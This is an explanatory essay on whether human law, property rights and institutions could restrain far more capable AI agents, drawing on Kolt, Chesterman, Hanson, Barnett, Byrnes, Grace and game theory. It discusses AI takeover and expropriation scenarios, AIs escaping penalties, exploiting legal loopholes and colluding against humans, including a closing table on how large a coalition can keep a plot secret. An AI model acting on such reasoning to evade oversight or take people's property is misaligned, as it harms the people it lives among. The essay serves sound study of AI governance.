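# Whether human law and institutions can constrain advanced AI agents

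## Three ways a law could restrain an AI agent

Laws and property rights let people of very unequal strength live side by side without the strong simply taking what they want. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, think the same arrangements could restrain AI systems far more capable than any person. Others expect these arrangements to fail just when people come to depend on them. Suppose a woman owns a house, some savings and a few shares, and an AI system that can out-plan her lawyer, her bank and the local police has a use for the land and the money. What would stop it from taking them?

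The system in this case is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by acting in the world with little human direction. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. A start-up founder sends one agent to scrape websites for market research, another to search patent databases for ideas and a third to write forecasts for investors, then lets them work unsupervised. Any of them could break the law without being told to, by ignoring a website's terms of service, infringing an inventor's rights or misleading the investors.

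An agent is misaligned when its goals differ at least partly from those its makers or users want it to have. If a human thief orders an agent to empty the woman's accounts, the police can at least look for the thief. The case is harder when a misaligned agent seeks her property for its own purposes.

She stands to lose a set of property rights. A property right is a claim, respected by others or enforceable against them, to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. Taking her property without consent or compensation is expropriation, whether a burglar, a government or a machine does it. Her title to the house depends on institutions, which are lasting sets of rules together with the people or bodies that apply and enforce them, such as a land registry with its clerks. She lives under the rule of law if public, general rules bind the strong as well as the weak and impartial bodies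 apply them. Kolt, drawing on the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz, adds that people must be able to understand the rules and comply with them, and that the rules must stay stable enough for people to know what they are.

If an AI agent wants to take a woman's house, another statute forbidding AI agents to steal would not by itself make her safer, because theft is already illegal. In 1910 the American jurist Roscoe Pound distinguished "law in books" from "law in action". For example, drivers often ignore a low speed limit on an empty road. Kolt calls AI agents de facto subjects of law, because their conduct will either comply with the law or violate it whatever their legal status. This is true of the agent that wants the house, but it doesn't protect the woman, who needs something that changes what the agent does.

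### Penalty, built-in obedience and interest

One way a law could restrain an AI agent is by threatening a penalty. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin understood laws as a sovereign's commands, backed by the power and the will to punish. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him. The penalties Kolt lists for AI agents include confiscating their assets, barring them from certain activities, and altering, disabling or destroying them.

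Kolt identifies a problem at each step. Developers may not want to build products that a court can switch off, because they would lose money when it did. An agent more capable than the people policing it may be impossible to switch off. Even penalties that the authorities can inflict may not work, because an AI's motives could differ greatly from those of a person or a company, and nobody knows whether the threat of deletion would deter it as the threat of prison deters a burglar. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) argues that licensing, liability and sanctions all "presume enforceability", and that a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in almost every field of thought, might foresee and neutralise any attempt to limit it, or persuade people to help it.

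That objection is strong if human police act alone, but weaker if the enforcers are AI agents too. If many agents of similar strength were ready to punish a thief among them, the thief might have reason to fear them even though no human could punish it. Similarly, even a very clever person cannot defeat everyone else together. Whether this deterrent works depends largely on how evenly power is spread among the agents, and on whether the others would act when the victim is human.

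An agent might also obey the law because it is disposed to. Most people don't steal a neighbour's parcel from the doorstep, even when no one is watching. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an "internal point of view" from which people use rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct, whereas Holmes's bad man only predicts what the courts will do to him. Proposals for law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, rely on this kind of obedience. It is attractive because it needs no enforcer, so it could in principle work however much more powerful the agent is than the institutions governing it.

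For an AI agent to be disposed to obey the law, its developers have to build in that disposition and know that it is there. Kolt treats it as an open question whether researchers can do this, partly because AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test while missing its purpose. An agent could also learn only the letter of the law. Kolt borrows a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI all the world's financial information and all its laws, and tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier guesses that it would find loopholes, some of them beyond human comprehension. Even an agent that dependably obeys the law does so because it already has one of the goals its makers wanted. Its good conduct is therefore a success of alignment, though a narrower one than sharing human values in full. This approach offers no protection against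 an agent whose training failed to produce the disposition.

An agent that neither fears punishment nor cares about rules could still have reason to preserve the legal order, because it benefits from that order. A wholesaler big enough to cheat any corner shop usually pays its bills, since it relies on credit and contracts and would lose more by undermining them than it could gain from one shop. AI agents would probably have many uses for credit and contracts too. Kolt expects them to become "consumers of law": the market-research agent might buy data under a contract, and the product agent might license a patent, sign a non-disclosure agreement or try to enforce one in court.

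An agent that relies on the courts might still steal. Self-interest restrains it only if it would lose the benefits of the legal order by stealing, either because others would stop dealing with it or because that order would start to break down. Theft from people may not have the same effect as theft from other AIs.

The argument from first principles relies mainly on this route. It derives respect for law from the interests and situation of any rational agents, human or not, and treats penalties as something the agents would impose on one another. Proposals to let AIs own property and make contracts try to strengthen the same interest by giving AIs more to lose. The argument from analogy holds that law will protect people from AIs as it already protects retirees, immigrants and lone citizens from those who could overpower them, because the cases are alike in the respects that matter. This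 argument is harder to assign to one route because all of the routes operate together in the human cases. A young worker who leaves a pensioner's savings alone may fear prison, think theft is wrong, and expect to be old one day. The analogy extends to AI only so far as whatever actually protects the pensioner would also work on an AI, so a good deal of the dispute is about which of these motives protects the pensioner.

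### Some terms from game theory

Whether an interest in the law is enough depends on what each party could gain by breaking it while others obey. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for these situations.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no party gains by abandoning alone. In Britain, for example, a driver who would rather drive on the right gains nothing by switching while everyone else keeps left, and so would keep left even without police enforcement. Driving on the right would also be an equilibrium, as it is in France. So an argument that a legal order is an equilibrium does not show that AI agents would arrive at it, or prefer it to an order in which people own nothing.

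In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Two flatmates can face one over the washing-up. Each would rather enjoy a clean kitchen for free if the other washes up, and would rather not be the only one scrubbing if the other doesn't. So the dishes pile up, which both like less than sharing the work. Wanting what is best for everyone does not solve this. The flatmates need a penalty for shirking, or a long enough future together that shirking today could leave them worse off later.

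An assurance game, or stag hunt, is more hopeful because cooperating is best for each party as long as the other cooperates too. Two people moving a piano both want to lift it, but neither wants to lift alone and hurt their back. Neither is tempted to cheat, so they only need confidence in each other, which counting to three often provides. The argument from first principles depends heavily on which of these situations AI agents would be in. If respecting property is like moving the piano, they mostly need to trust one another, but if it is like the washing-up, someone must punish cheating or remember who cheated.

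A focal point is an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station and whose phones are dead might both walk to the big clock, though it has no authority over them and may not be the most convenient spot. Existing property law could be a focal point for AI agents, since it already defines who owns what and every agent trained on human writing would know about it. This could fail if agents have other ways of communicating, because they would have less need of a focal point. It could also fail with a single dominant AI, meaning one AI or a group acting as one that is stronger than everyone else combined, because it might not need to coordinate with anyone.

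### The law in late 2026

Under current law, however, AI systems "remain tools and property", according to Chesterman, with their creators responsible for the harm they do and their users for misuse. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties, including companies and, in New Zealand, a river. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own a house, sue or be sued. When software places an order or concludes a trade, American law under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act can treat the deal as valid without treating the software as a party. Kolt notes that agents could get around their lack of legal standing by hiring humans to act for them, and websites already offer this service.

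If an agent took the woman's savings tomorrow, she would have to pursue the company that made it or the person who ran it. The penalty falls on people, and affects the agent only through what those people decide to do to it. The newest American statutes work the same way, putting duties on the developers of the largest models. These are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law in late 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, which *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes as mirroring them. According to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), the developers must draw up protocols to prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack, and Illinois also requires an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies. The risks covered by the California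 and New York acts include, as Kolt points out, a model doing something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but the model itself still commits no crime.

AI agents also have little stake in property law at present, because they cannot hold property. Governments could change that by granting them legal personality. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could do this, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He rejects the comparison with companies because a company is a collection of human beings and its decisions can be traced to them. In 2017 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that a self-driving car with no assets could not pay damages, while its manufacturer could shift the blame to it. This is a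 good objection to giving an AI duties without assets. It has less force against proposals that would give AIs assets, since a court could seize them. Chesterman would reconsider recognition if a system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

At least four American states had laws against AI personhood by late 2026. Idaho's *House Bill 720* (2022) and Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbid granting personhood to AI. North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) and an April 2026 Tennessee law, listed on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, are milder and exclude AI from the definition of "person" in each state's code. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) notes that North Dakota's definition guides the reading of statutes but does not prohibit granting personhood as such.

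The Idaho and Utah laws target more than AI. Liebman reads them as a backlash against campaigns for the rights of animals, nature and sentient machines, and Utah's list of things that can never be persons includes weather and astronomical objects. Other sponsors focused more on AI. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. A common worry, close to Chesterman's, is that companies will shift the blame for accidents onto their software.

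More such bills have failed or stalled than have passed. Oklahoma's passed the House 94 to 2, but HPPR reported that it then stalled in the Senate. Missouri's appears not to have passed in the 2026 session, based on the legal tracker Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026). An Ohio bill would deny AI systems legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*. In November, Trau (2026) wrote in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the legislature would probably pass no AI rules before its December deadline. A Kentucky state representative proposed a similar law in September that would also stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

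Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine such laws and bills and objects that none has an expiry date or any provision for scientific review. Legislatures can still repeal the laws, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's in court. While the laws are in force, they rule out letting an AI own property in those states as a way to win its respect for property law, but they don't stop an agent from taking the woman's house.

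## The argument from analogy with retirees, immigrants and lone citizens

In 2009 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked his students what sort of robots they wanted in the future, counting AIs of all kinds as robots. Most wanted weak robots that would be short, stupid, easy to kill and without values of their own. They said that if Hanson himself chose to become a robot, he should lose all human privileges. Around the same time, two dozen experts at a workshop were more willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that both groups had missed the main point.

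Suppose the woman with the house and the savings had to emigrate. Hanson expects she would look for a country where she knew and liked some people, could sell her skills, could buy things cheaply and did not have to fear for her life or belongings. She would be unlikely to choose one because its people were short and sickly, or because of their answers to the World Values Survey, which polls many countries about beliefs. If she were retiring, she would care less about the job market but just as much about safety from thieves. Hanson thinks a country should judge immigrants in a similar way, by whether they are capable and law-abiding.

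His argument about robots then runs as follows:

1. Someone choosing a country to live in, or immigrants to live beside, should care a lot about whether the people there obey the law and fairly little about whether they share his or her values.
2. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, choosing robots is like choosing immigrants, because both sides have something to trade.
3. Once robots are vastly more capable, it is like choosing a country to retire in. People will have few skills to sell, so they will mainly need robots that respect their property.
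4. If robots use the same law to keep the peace with people as they use among themselves, people can live on what they own. The economy would be so rich that even a modest holding should buy a comfortable life.

Hanson concludes that people should work hardest on creating and preserving good law that people and robots both accept, and worry less about giving robots the right values.

Hanson allows some exceptions. Natives have reason to care about immigrants' values if the immigrants could vote to overturn the law, or might be unhappy enough to revolt. A keen hiker might also prefer newcomers who dislike hiking and won't crowd the trails, though Hanson expects such effects to be small. The revolt exception matters much more with AI, because advanced AI agents might win a revolt that few immigrant groups could.

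The fourth premise is also conditional, and the comparison with retirement cannot show that its condition holds. A retiree choosing between Portugal and Costa Rica can look up the burglary rates, and both countries already have police. People choosing robots would know what to look for, but would still need a way to get it. One commenter under the post pointed out that if engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they could presumably give them other good values too, such as non-violence, and that if engineers can't instil values at all, the robots need some other reason to obey.

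### Why majorities leave small groups alone

Hanson offered such a reason the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He quoted his 1994 essay about uploads, hypothetical human minds copied from brains into computers, in which he asked why short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall people. They probably could if they coordinated, but they know that blond people might be the next victims, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore advised people to let uploads live and work among them and use the same institutions for loans and sales. He thought banishing uploads to space or treating them as property might be especially unwise.

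Hanson's 2009 post applies this argument to robots. Everyone else could agree to kill the retirees today and save the cost of keeping them. According to Hanson, one reason they don't is that this would be hard to organise, so the group of victims would have to be large enough to justify the effort. The first attack would also make later ones easier to organise, so each attacker would have to fear becoming a victim. Retirees who live among everyone else would hear of the plan early and could retaliate, resist or suggest a different victim. Killing them would disrupt their dealings with other people and hurt those who love them or think the killing is wrong. As long as robots stay well integrated with people and gain power gradually, peacefully and lawfully, Hanson sees no more reason for them to exterminate people than for people to exterminate everyone over 100.

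An upload is a copy of a person, though, and would presumably have that person's friends and conscience, while an AI might have neither. Hanson's points about cost and fear could still apply to an AI if it could become a victim itself.

Matthew Barnett, who argues for giving AIs legal rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), made a version of the argument based on the gap in power. He was commenting on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a post about how people could gradually lose influence to AI. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what "lawfully" could mean once people had lost their power. Barnett answered that every individual is already in that position. The rest of the world could easily kill you and take your possessions, but you probably don't live in fear of this because a legal and social framework protects you. He argued that AIs could likewise be stronger than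 people collectively and still live under laws that keep people safe.

The analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks the strong always take from the weak when they can. But it shows that law would protect people from AIs only if the two cases are alike in the relevant respects.

### Testing the human comparisons

An analogy is good when the feature that causes the result in the familiar case is also present in the new one. A fence that holds sheep will probably hold cows, because neither can climb it. Its success with sheep is no evidence that it will hold crows, even though crows and sheep are both warm-blooded and live in groups. Judging the analogy with the retiree or the lone citizen therefore requires finding what keeps that person safe and asking whether people living among far more capable AIs would have it too. Several things usually protect the same person at once, so it helps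 to look for cases where one of them is missing.

Retirees have relatives who would object to anyone robbing them, and in a democracy they can vote. Almost everyone also hopes to reach old age, so a worker who wants the state to seize pensions is putting his own at risk. AIs have no human relatives and will never grow old as humans do, and human votes would not restrain them once people had lost control of the government. Guive Assadi, who defends the wider argument and wants AIs to have property rights, declined in an interview to rest much on retirees because of "very human-specific norms about old people" (Filan 2026, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*).

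Retirees don't seem to need all of these protections, though. A childless Briton who retires to Spain may have no family there and no vote in its national elections, but her neighbours still don't take her flat. Few people expect to live past 100, yet centenarians keep their savings. These cases support Hanson's view, but neither removes every protection, since the Briton's neighbours hope to grow old and the centenarian often has family. Both can also call on police who are much stronger than a burglar.

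Immigrants differ from powerful AIs mainly because natives normally keep control of the army, the police and the courts, whereas in Hanson's later era the newcomers could take control of them if they wanted to. Barnett distinguishes two ways natives can lose relative power. Immigration reduces their share of votes and wealth, though trade can leave both groups better off, while an invading army takes power through violence. Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for keeping misaligned AIs from doing harm, replied that he doesn't count immigration as disempowerment. He worries about AIs that buy weapons, bribe people, hack computers or interfere with elections, and most of his concerns about disempowerment would go away if he were guaranteed that AIs would never break laws or lie. He and Barnett disagree about how likely AIs are to act like an invading army, which facts about immigrants won't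 settle because they hardly disagree about immigrants.

Barnett's lone citizen is weaker than everyone else combined, but so is every other citizen. In a town of 1,000 equally strong adults, a thief among them could face the other 999, who have good reason to stop him because a rule that let him keep his loot would put their own belongings at risk. If the town also had ten AIs, each as strong as 2,000 people, all the people together would be too weak to stop one AI from robbing somebody, and only the other nine AIs could help. A rule that let AIs rob people, but not other AIs, would not directly expose any of the nine, though they might have other reasons to step in. The lone citizen is safe largely because he lives among equals who face the same danger. Short people, tall people and blond people are also roughly equals, but people would not be the AIs' equals.

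### Companies and the ice cream seller

Companies are a closer match to AIs in one respect, because they are powerful agents that lack a human mind. In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a commenter writing as aogara raised this comparison with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. The commenter argued that companies and nation states don't have the psychology of individual people, and that competition pushes them to look after their own interests. If institutions can still steer them towards useful ends, they might do the same for misaligned AIs. This was a fair challenge to Byrnes, who had argued that human societies are peaceful largely because most people want very much to fit in.

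The comparison with companies holds in part, since a court could seize an AI's assets as it can a company's. But, as Chesterman objects, people make a company's decisions. A judge can jail its managers, its employees can refuse an order or call a newspaper, and, as Byrnes points out, all of them need breathable air. Byrnes adds that a company can grow only by slowly hiring staff, who may be incompetent or want something else, whereas an AI could copy itself and work with copies that share its goals. The law has also had mixed success in constraining companies. Byrnes mentions leaded petrol, the aggressive marketing of cigarettes and opioids, and companies that gain control of their own regulators.

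Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people and uses legal devices that the ice cream seller may never understand, but it doesn't expropriate him. Assadi infers that a large gap in sophistication need not lead to theft, provided both sides started out in the same system of property rights. Filan thought this was a good argument for thinking that few new abilities would shut people out of the system, but a bad one for thinking that none would.

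A simpler explanation of why the man keeps his cart is that the police are stronger than Amazon. Amazon has more money and better software than he does, but it has no army. States have armies and no police force above them, so in this respect they resemble very powerful AIs more than companies do. Most states are at peace with their neighbours most of the time, but they rely on their own forces and their allies more than on any court, and they sometimes invade one another. A commenter on Hanson's first post similarly argued that fair markets have existed only where people stopped the powerful from cheating, so a law shared with robots would need effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power.

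Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) use corporations to support a more modest claim. They want AIs to have private-law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, and they point out that corporations already have these rights without being human. This is good evidence that a legal system can give rights to AIs, but it doesn't show whether AIs would then respect other people's rights.

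### Dodos, dolphins and a city owned by mice

Critics prefer to compare people with animals. Turner asked Barnett whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep people out of their habitats. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the example of the dodo, which died out after sailors reached Mauritius, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that people did not respect the dodo's property rights, and that the few laws that protect pets and ecosystems follow human values and tastes. A man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and they expect that an AI that took people's belongings wouldn't get one among other AIs.

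Comparisons with animals have to pass the same test as comparisons with people. Dodos were much weaker than sailors, but they also could not understand an offer, keep a promise or take a complaint to court. People among powerful AIs should worry if dodos went unprotected because they were weak, but may be in a much better position if the reason was that dodos could not make agreements.

Katja Grace (2023) favours the second explanation in the case of ants. Humans don't trade with ants, and people sometimes infer from this that AIs won't trade with humans, assuming that ants have nothing worth buying. Grace thinks ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing insects off crops, and that people could get almost none of it by force. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so she guesses that $5 would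 attract them. Judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, such a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, which she reckons is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by a human costs around $35 an hour in the United States. People miss out on this trade because they can't tell ants what they want or that they would pay for it. AIs can talk to people, so this barrier would not exist between them.

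Grace's numbers are guesses, but they make it hard to believe that people ignore ants only because ants are weak. She sees a limit to the argument, because ants can do things that people can't, and she expects that people will eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people.

Being able to make a deal is also different from having a secure property right. One of Grace's examples is telling ants to leave a house so that nobody has to kill them. Both sides do better than if the ants were killed, but the ants still have to leave. Byrnes describes a similar bargain for humans, in which AIs strong enough to take everything offer people a painless death if they don't resist.

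Barnett gives three reasons why AIs might treat people better than people treat wild animals. People can negotiate, plan and organise. AIs may want to protect less capable agents because newer AIs could one day surpass them too. And people might upgrade themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds. He also argues that a group becomes less worth attacking as it loses influence, and gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who almost never obstruct anyone. This argument is hard to reconcile with his picture of people living like retirees on land, businesses and investments, because if they still own a large share of the world, they have something worth taking.

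Filan raised the case of pigs, which people kill even though pigs seem to have some grasp of not wanting to die. Assadi replied that animals don't observe a rule against killing themselves. He added that most people have never considered that AIs might one day treat them the way people treat pigs, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan had the impression that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians, even though they have had reason to consider that possibility.

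Judges have given reasons for refusing rights to animals, and those reasons have different implications for people living among AIs. American courts and legislatures do not yet treat animals as legal persons (Bryant, 2025). A New York court held that a chimpanzee named Tommy could not be a person because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, according to a court filing on the website of the Nonhuman Rights Project, which had sued on his behalf. People would pass that test, since they can sign contracts and pay damages. But infants can't bear duties either, and they have rights. When the group raised this, a court answered that infants are still "members of the human community", the UK Human Rights Blog (2018) reports. If that is the real reason, rights go to members of the community that runs the courts, and courts run by AIs might not count people as members.

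Unlike all these animals, people begin inside the law. To account for this difference, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city founded so that mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions, by running over a board with different options written on it. The human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power. They don't claim to know when or how, but they think an arrangement so far from equilibrium would not last.

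This is the best of the animal comparisons, because the law starts out on the side of the weak. But the mice don't know they own anything, and wouldn't notice if the board disappeared. A toddler who inherits a block of flats is almost as helpless, yet will probably still own it at eighteen, because a court can punish the adults who manage it if they steal. The danger is greater when the guardian also controls the government. Edward V became king of England in 1483 at the age of twelve, and within three months his uncle Richard, who was governing on his behalf, had taken the throne. In the mouse city, everyone who could enforce the law would gain by ignoring it. AIs might be in the same position, but that depends on how far their interests conflict and on what they would lose if the law broke down.

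### Two explanations of the same peace

Barnett and Byrnes draw opposite lessons from peaceful human societies because they explain the peace differently. Barnett thinks people seldom steal because societies have developed rules that make stealing a poor strategy. Property, contracts and banks spread because they worked, so he expects rational AIs facing similar problems to adopt similar habits. Byrnes thinks almost everyone has an innate desire to do what would look good to the people they respect. He estimates that about 1% of people are sociopaths, who don't care about prevailing norms. The other 99% will punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off, and most police officers and judges are among them. If nearly all agents were like the 1%, Byrnes argues, a society would have to worry much more about who had access to weapons and money.

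Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers have very little private property, and that a skilled hunter who refuses to share his kills may face ridicule, ostracism or even murder. This supports Barnett's claim that people are not born respecting property. But it is also compatible with Byrnes's view, because people who are born wanting to fit in would share meat in one society and repay loans in another.

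More comparisons of this kind won't resolve the disagreement, because the cases differ in too many ways. Pensioners and ice cream sellers are safe and dodos were not, but they also differ in species, in their ability to bargain, in who cares about them and in whether they can call the police. Anyone who says that people among AIs would be more like pensioners than dodos is assuming which of these differences matters. To defend that assumption, they need to explain why law works among people and whether it would work for the same reason when the strongest agents are AIs.

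## The argument from first principles: why law holds among self-interested agents

The argument from first principles tries to establish whether law would hold among AIs by examining why it holds among people, rather than by relying on precedent. The first step is to identify what keeps law in force among people, and the second is to check whether each cause depends on being human. If enough of the causes would work on any agents that want things and can plan, law should hold among AIs too, even if they have little in common with human groups such as pensioners or immigrants.

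Katja Grace makes this argument in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* She had doubted Hanson's view that law is people's best protection from superintelligent robots, because she expected laws to help only while AIs were about as limited as people are. Thinking about why law holds changed her mind somewhat.

### A commitment to side with the victim

Grace doubts that a calculation about one AI and one person holds for a world with many of each. In the calculation, an AI gains by taking a woman's house if the house is worth more to it than the cost of the theft plus the value of whatever she would have produced for it. Once machines can do her work more cheaply, the prospect of losing that work no longer makes the theft unprofitable, and theft looks inevitable.

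Among 100 agents with no law, none stronger than the rest combined, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. The group would be better off if the fighting stopped, but whoever is on top gains by stealing. According to Grace, law ends the fighting because a large majority commits in advance to siding with the victim of any attack. If five of the 100 rob a sixth, they face the other 94. Grace uses "law" only for rules that serve this purpose. If politicians made it legal to steal from Lebanese people, she would count that as breaking the law.

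The commitment lasts until agents who hold most of the power abandon it together and agree, for example, to rob the humans. Grace finds four things that prevent this today: fear of exposure and fear of precedent, which seem general, and compassion and conformity, which may be specific to people.

Exposure endangers a plotter because he needs a majority to change sides at the same moment. Until they do, he is a criminal, and everyone he approaches can report him and has good reason to, since others may punish them for keeping quiet. Each new recruit also makes a leak more likely, and a bigger plot provokes a harsher response.

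Hanson also gives fear of precedent as one reason nobody kills the retirees. If 51 of 100 agents robbed the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then rob the remaining 25. Grace thinks this prospect would deter many of the 51 from joining the first robbery.

How much the fear of precedent would deter them depends on their attitude to risk. Suppose the robberies continued until only two agents were left. Each of the original 51 would have about a 4% chance of ending up with half of everything and a 96% chance of ending up with nothing. Few people would take that bet. But if the fighting destroyed nothing, the average payoff would be nearly double what each agent started with, so an AI that cared only about the average would accept. Fear of precedent would stop such an AI only if it expected the conflict to destroy about half of everything.

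Compassion probably helps law hold among people. Grace suspects that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even with a guarantee that everything would go back to normal afterwards. Conformity probably helps too, since people who copy their neighbours tend to leave things as they are. But conformity can also speed up a collapse, because conformists follow once enough others have changed sides. Grace doesn't know whether advanced AIs would conform more or less than people do, but copying makes more sense when other agents have good judgement.

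### Why anyone keeps the commitment

Grace's majority protects people only if its members turn up to help. It is easy to promise to defend a stranger against five robbers, but actually doing so is dangerous, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Giving the job to the police doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to make the police do it.

The economist David Friedman starts from this puzzle in *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), which explains property without relying on morality or a state. He uses the idea of a focal point, from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits that book with a fundamental influence on game theory. Friedman illustrates the idea with two people who see the same list of numbers, including 2, 9, 25, 69, 73 and 100, and win a prize if they separately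 choose the same one. Mathematicians will probably settle on 2, the only even prime, and most other people on 100.

Property can work in the same way. Suppose two farmers live on opposite sides of a stream, with no government, and are about equally good at fighting. Both would gain by agreeing who owns what, and the stream is the obvious place to divide the land. If one farmer later demands a small tribute, the other may refuse even though paying would cost him less than fighting, because once he pays anything there is no obvious point where the demands would stop. Friedman gives the same explanation for Britain's 1982 war for the Falkland Islands, which cost far more than the islands were worth.

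He compares such owners with territorial animals in *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010). The animal that holds a territory fights harder the further an intruder comes in. A fight to the death usually leaves even the winner worse off, so the intruder retreats unless one animal is much stronger. The farmers also need to be roughly equal in strength, so a woman facing a far stronger AI would need allies. In medieval Iceland the courts decided cases but no government enforced their judgments, so a man who won his case relied on kin and friends to collect. Someone too weak to do this could transfer his claim to a stronger man.

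Friedman's account also requires both sides to classify the options in similar ways. People from different cultures may see different lines as obvious, and he expects more violence where cultures meet. He adds that "to a mind of sufficient scope every number is unique", so a focal point exists only for players who classify things in limited and shared ways.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether AIs share people's focal points. They gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one question, players chose between champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, and tried to make the same choice as an unseen partner. On an index where random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement scores 5, people scored 4.33, mostly by choosing money. The main group of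 models scored 2.71 and most often chose chocolate. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

Across all the questions, the models often coordinated as well as people or better, but more reasoning did not help. One model often produced elaborate arguments and then picked the first option on a shuffled list. AIs might therefore agree among themselves on property lines that differ from the ones people would draw. But existing law is far better known than a list of prizes, and when Aharon and colleagues told the models to think about human culture, their agreement rose to the human level or above.

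Farmers of equal strength can police each other, but a government is stronger than any one citizen. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. A king who needs the support of at least one of two groups can rob one and share the takings with the other. He would fall if both resisted, but they may disagree about what counts as an abuse, and the group that shares the takings has a reason not to resist. A constitution can help by settling in advance which acts everyone will resist. If the citizens would act on it, the king stays within its limits out of self-interest.

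Weingast applies this to England's Glorious Revolution. The Tories had backed the Crown against their Whig rivals, until James II turned on the Tories too. In 1688 the two parties combined to replace him, and the next year the Bill of Rights listed things no monarch was allowed to do. When the Crown attacked the Whigs, the Tories had good reason to fear the precedent, but they didn't act until the Crown attacked them too.

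Hadfield and Weingast (2010), in *What is Law?*, model whether agents who care nothing for one another would punish a wrong done to somebody else. Two buyers deal separately with one seller, who sometimes gets a chance to cheat one of them, and the buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for a while. Suppose each pays £10 for goods that cost the seller £6 to make properly, which leaves a profit of £4 per buyer. The seller saves £6 by delivering junk to one of them. That is more than the £4 the seller loses if only the cheated buyer stays away next time, but less than the £8 lost if both do, so cheating is unprofitable only when the other buyer joins the boycott.

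In the model, the second buyer joins the boycott to maintain the threat of future ones, even though she has lost nothing and must go without what the seller offers. If she doesn't join, the seller and the other buyer will conclude that she no longer thinks the system worth supporting, and then nothing will protect her either. Both buyers also have to know which acts call for a boycott, so they need an institution, such as a court or a council of elders, that classifies acts publicly and unambiguously. Its rulings must match each buyer's own idea of a wrong often enough to make enforcing them worthwhile. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rules must be general, stable, impersonal and open to everyone's arguments, which is close to what legal philosophers mean by the rule of law.

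The model proves that a legal order can exist without kindness or a government. But its boycott works only if both buyers take part, so neither can leave it to the other. In Grace's much larger majority, one agent could decide not to take part without weakening the threat much, and each would be tempted to do so.

### How many agents a plot needs

Having fewer enforcers would make shirking harder but plotting easier. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful, independent agents, and each has a 5% chance of exposing a plot it hears about. A plotter needs 50 recruits to form a majority of 51, and the chance that all 50 keep quiet is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Among three equal agents, the plotter needs only one recruit, and the plot stays secret 95% of the time.

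| Equal, independent agents | Recruits needed | Chance of secrecy if each recruit exposes the plot with probability 5% | Chance of secrecy if the probability is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 30 | 15 | 46% | 86% |
| 100 | 50 | 8% | 61% |

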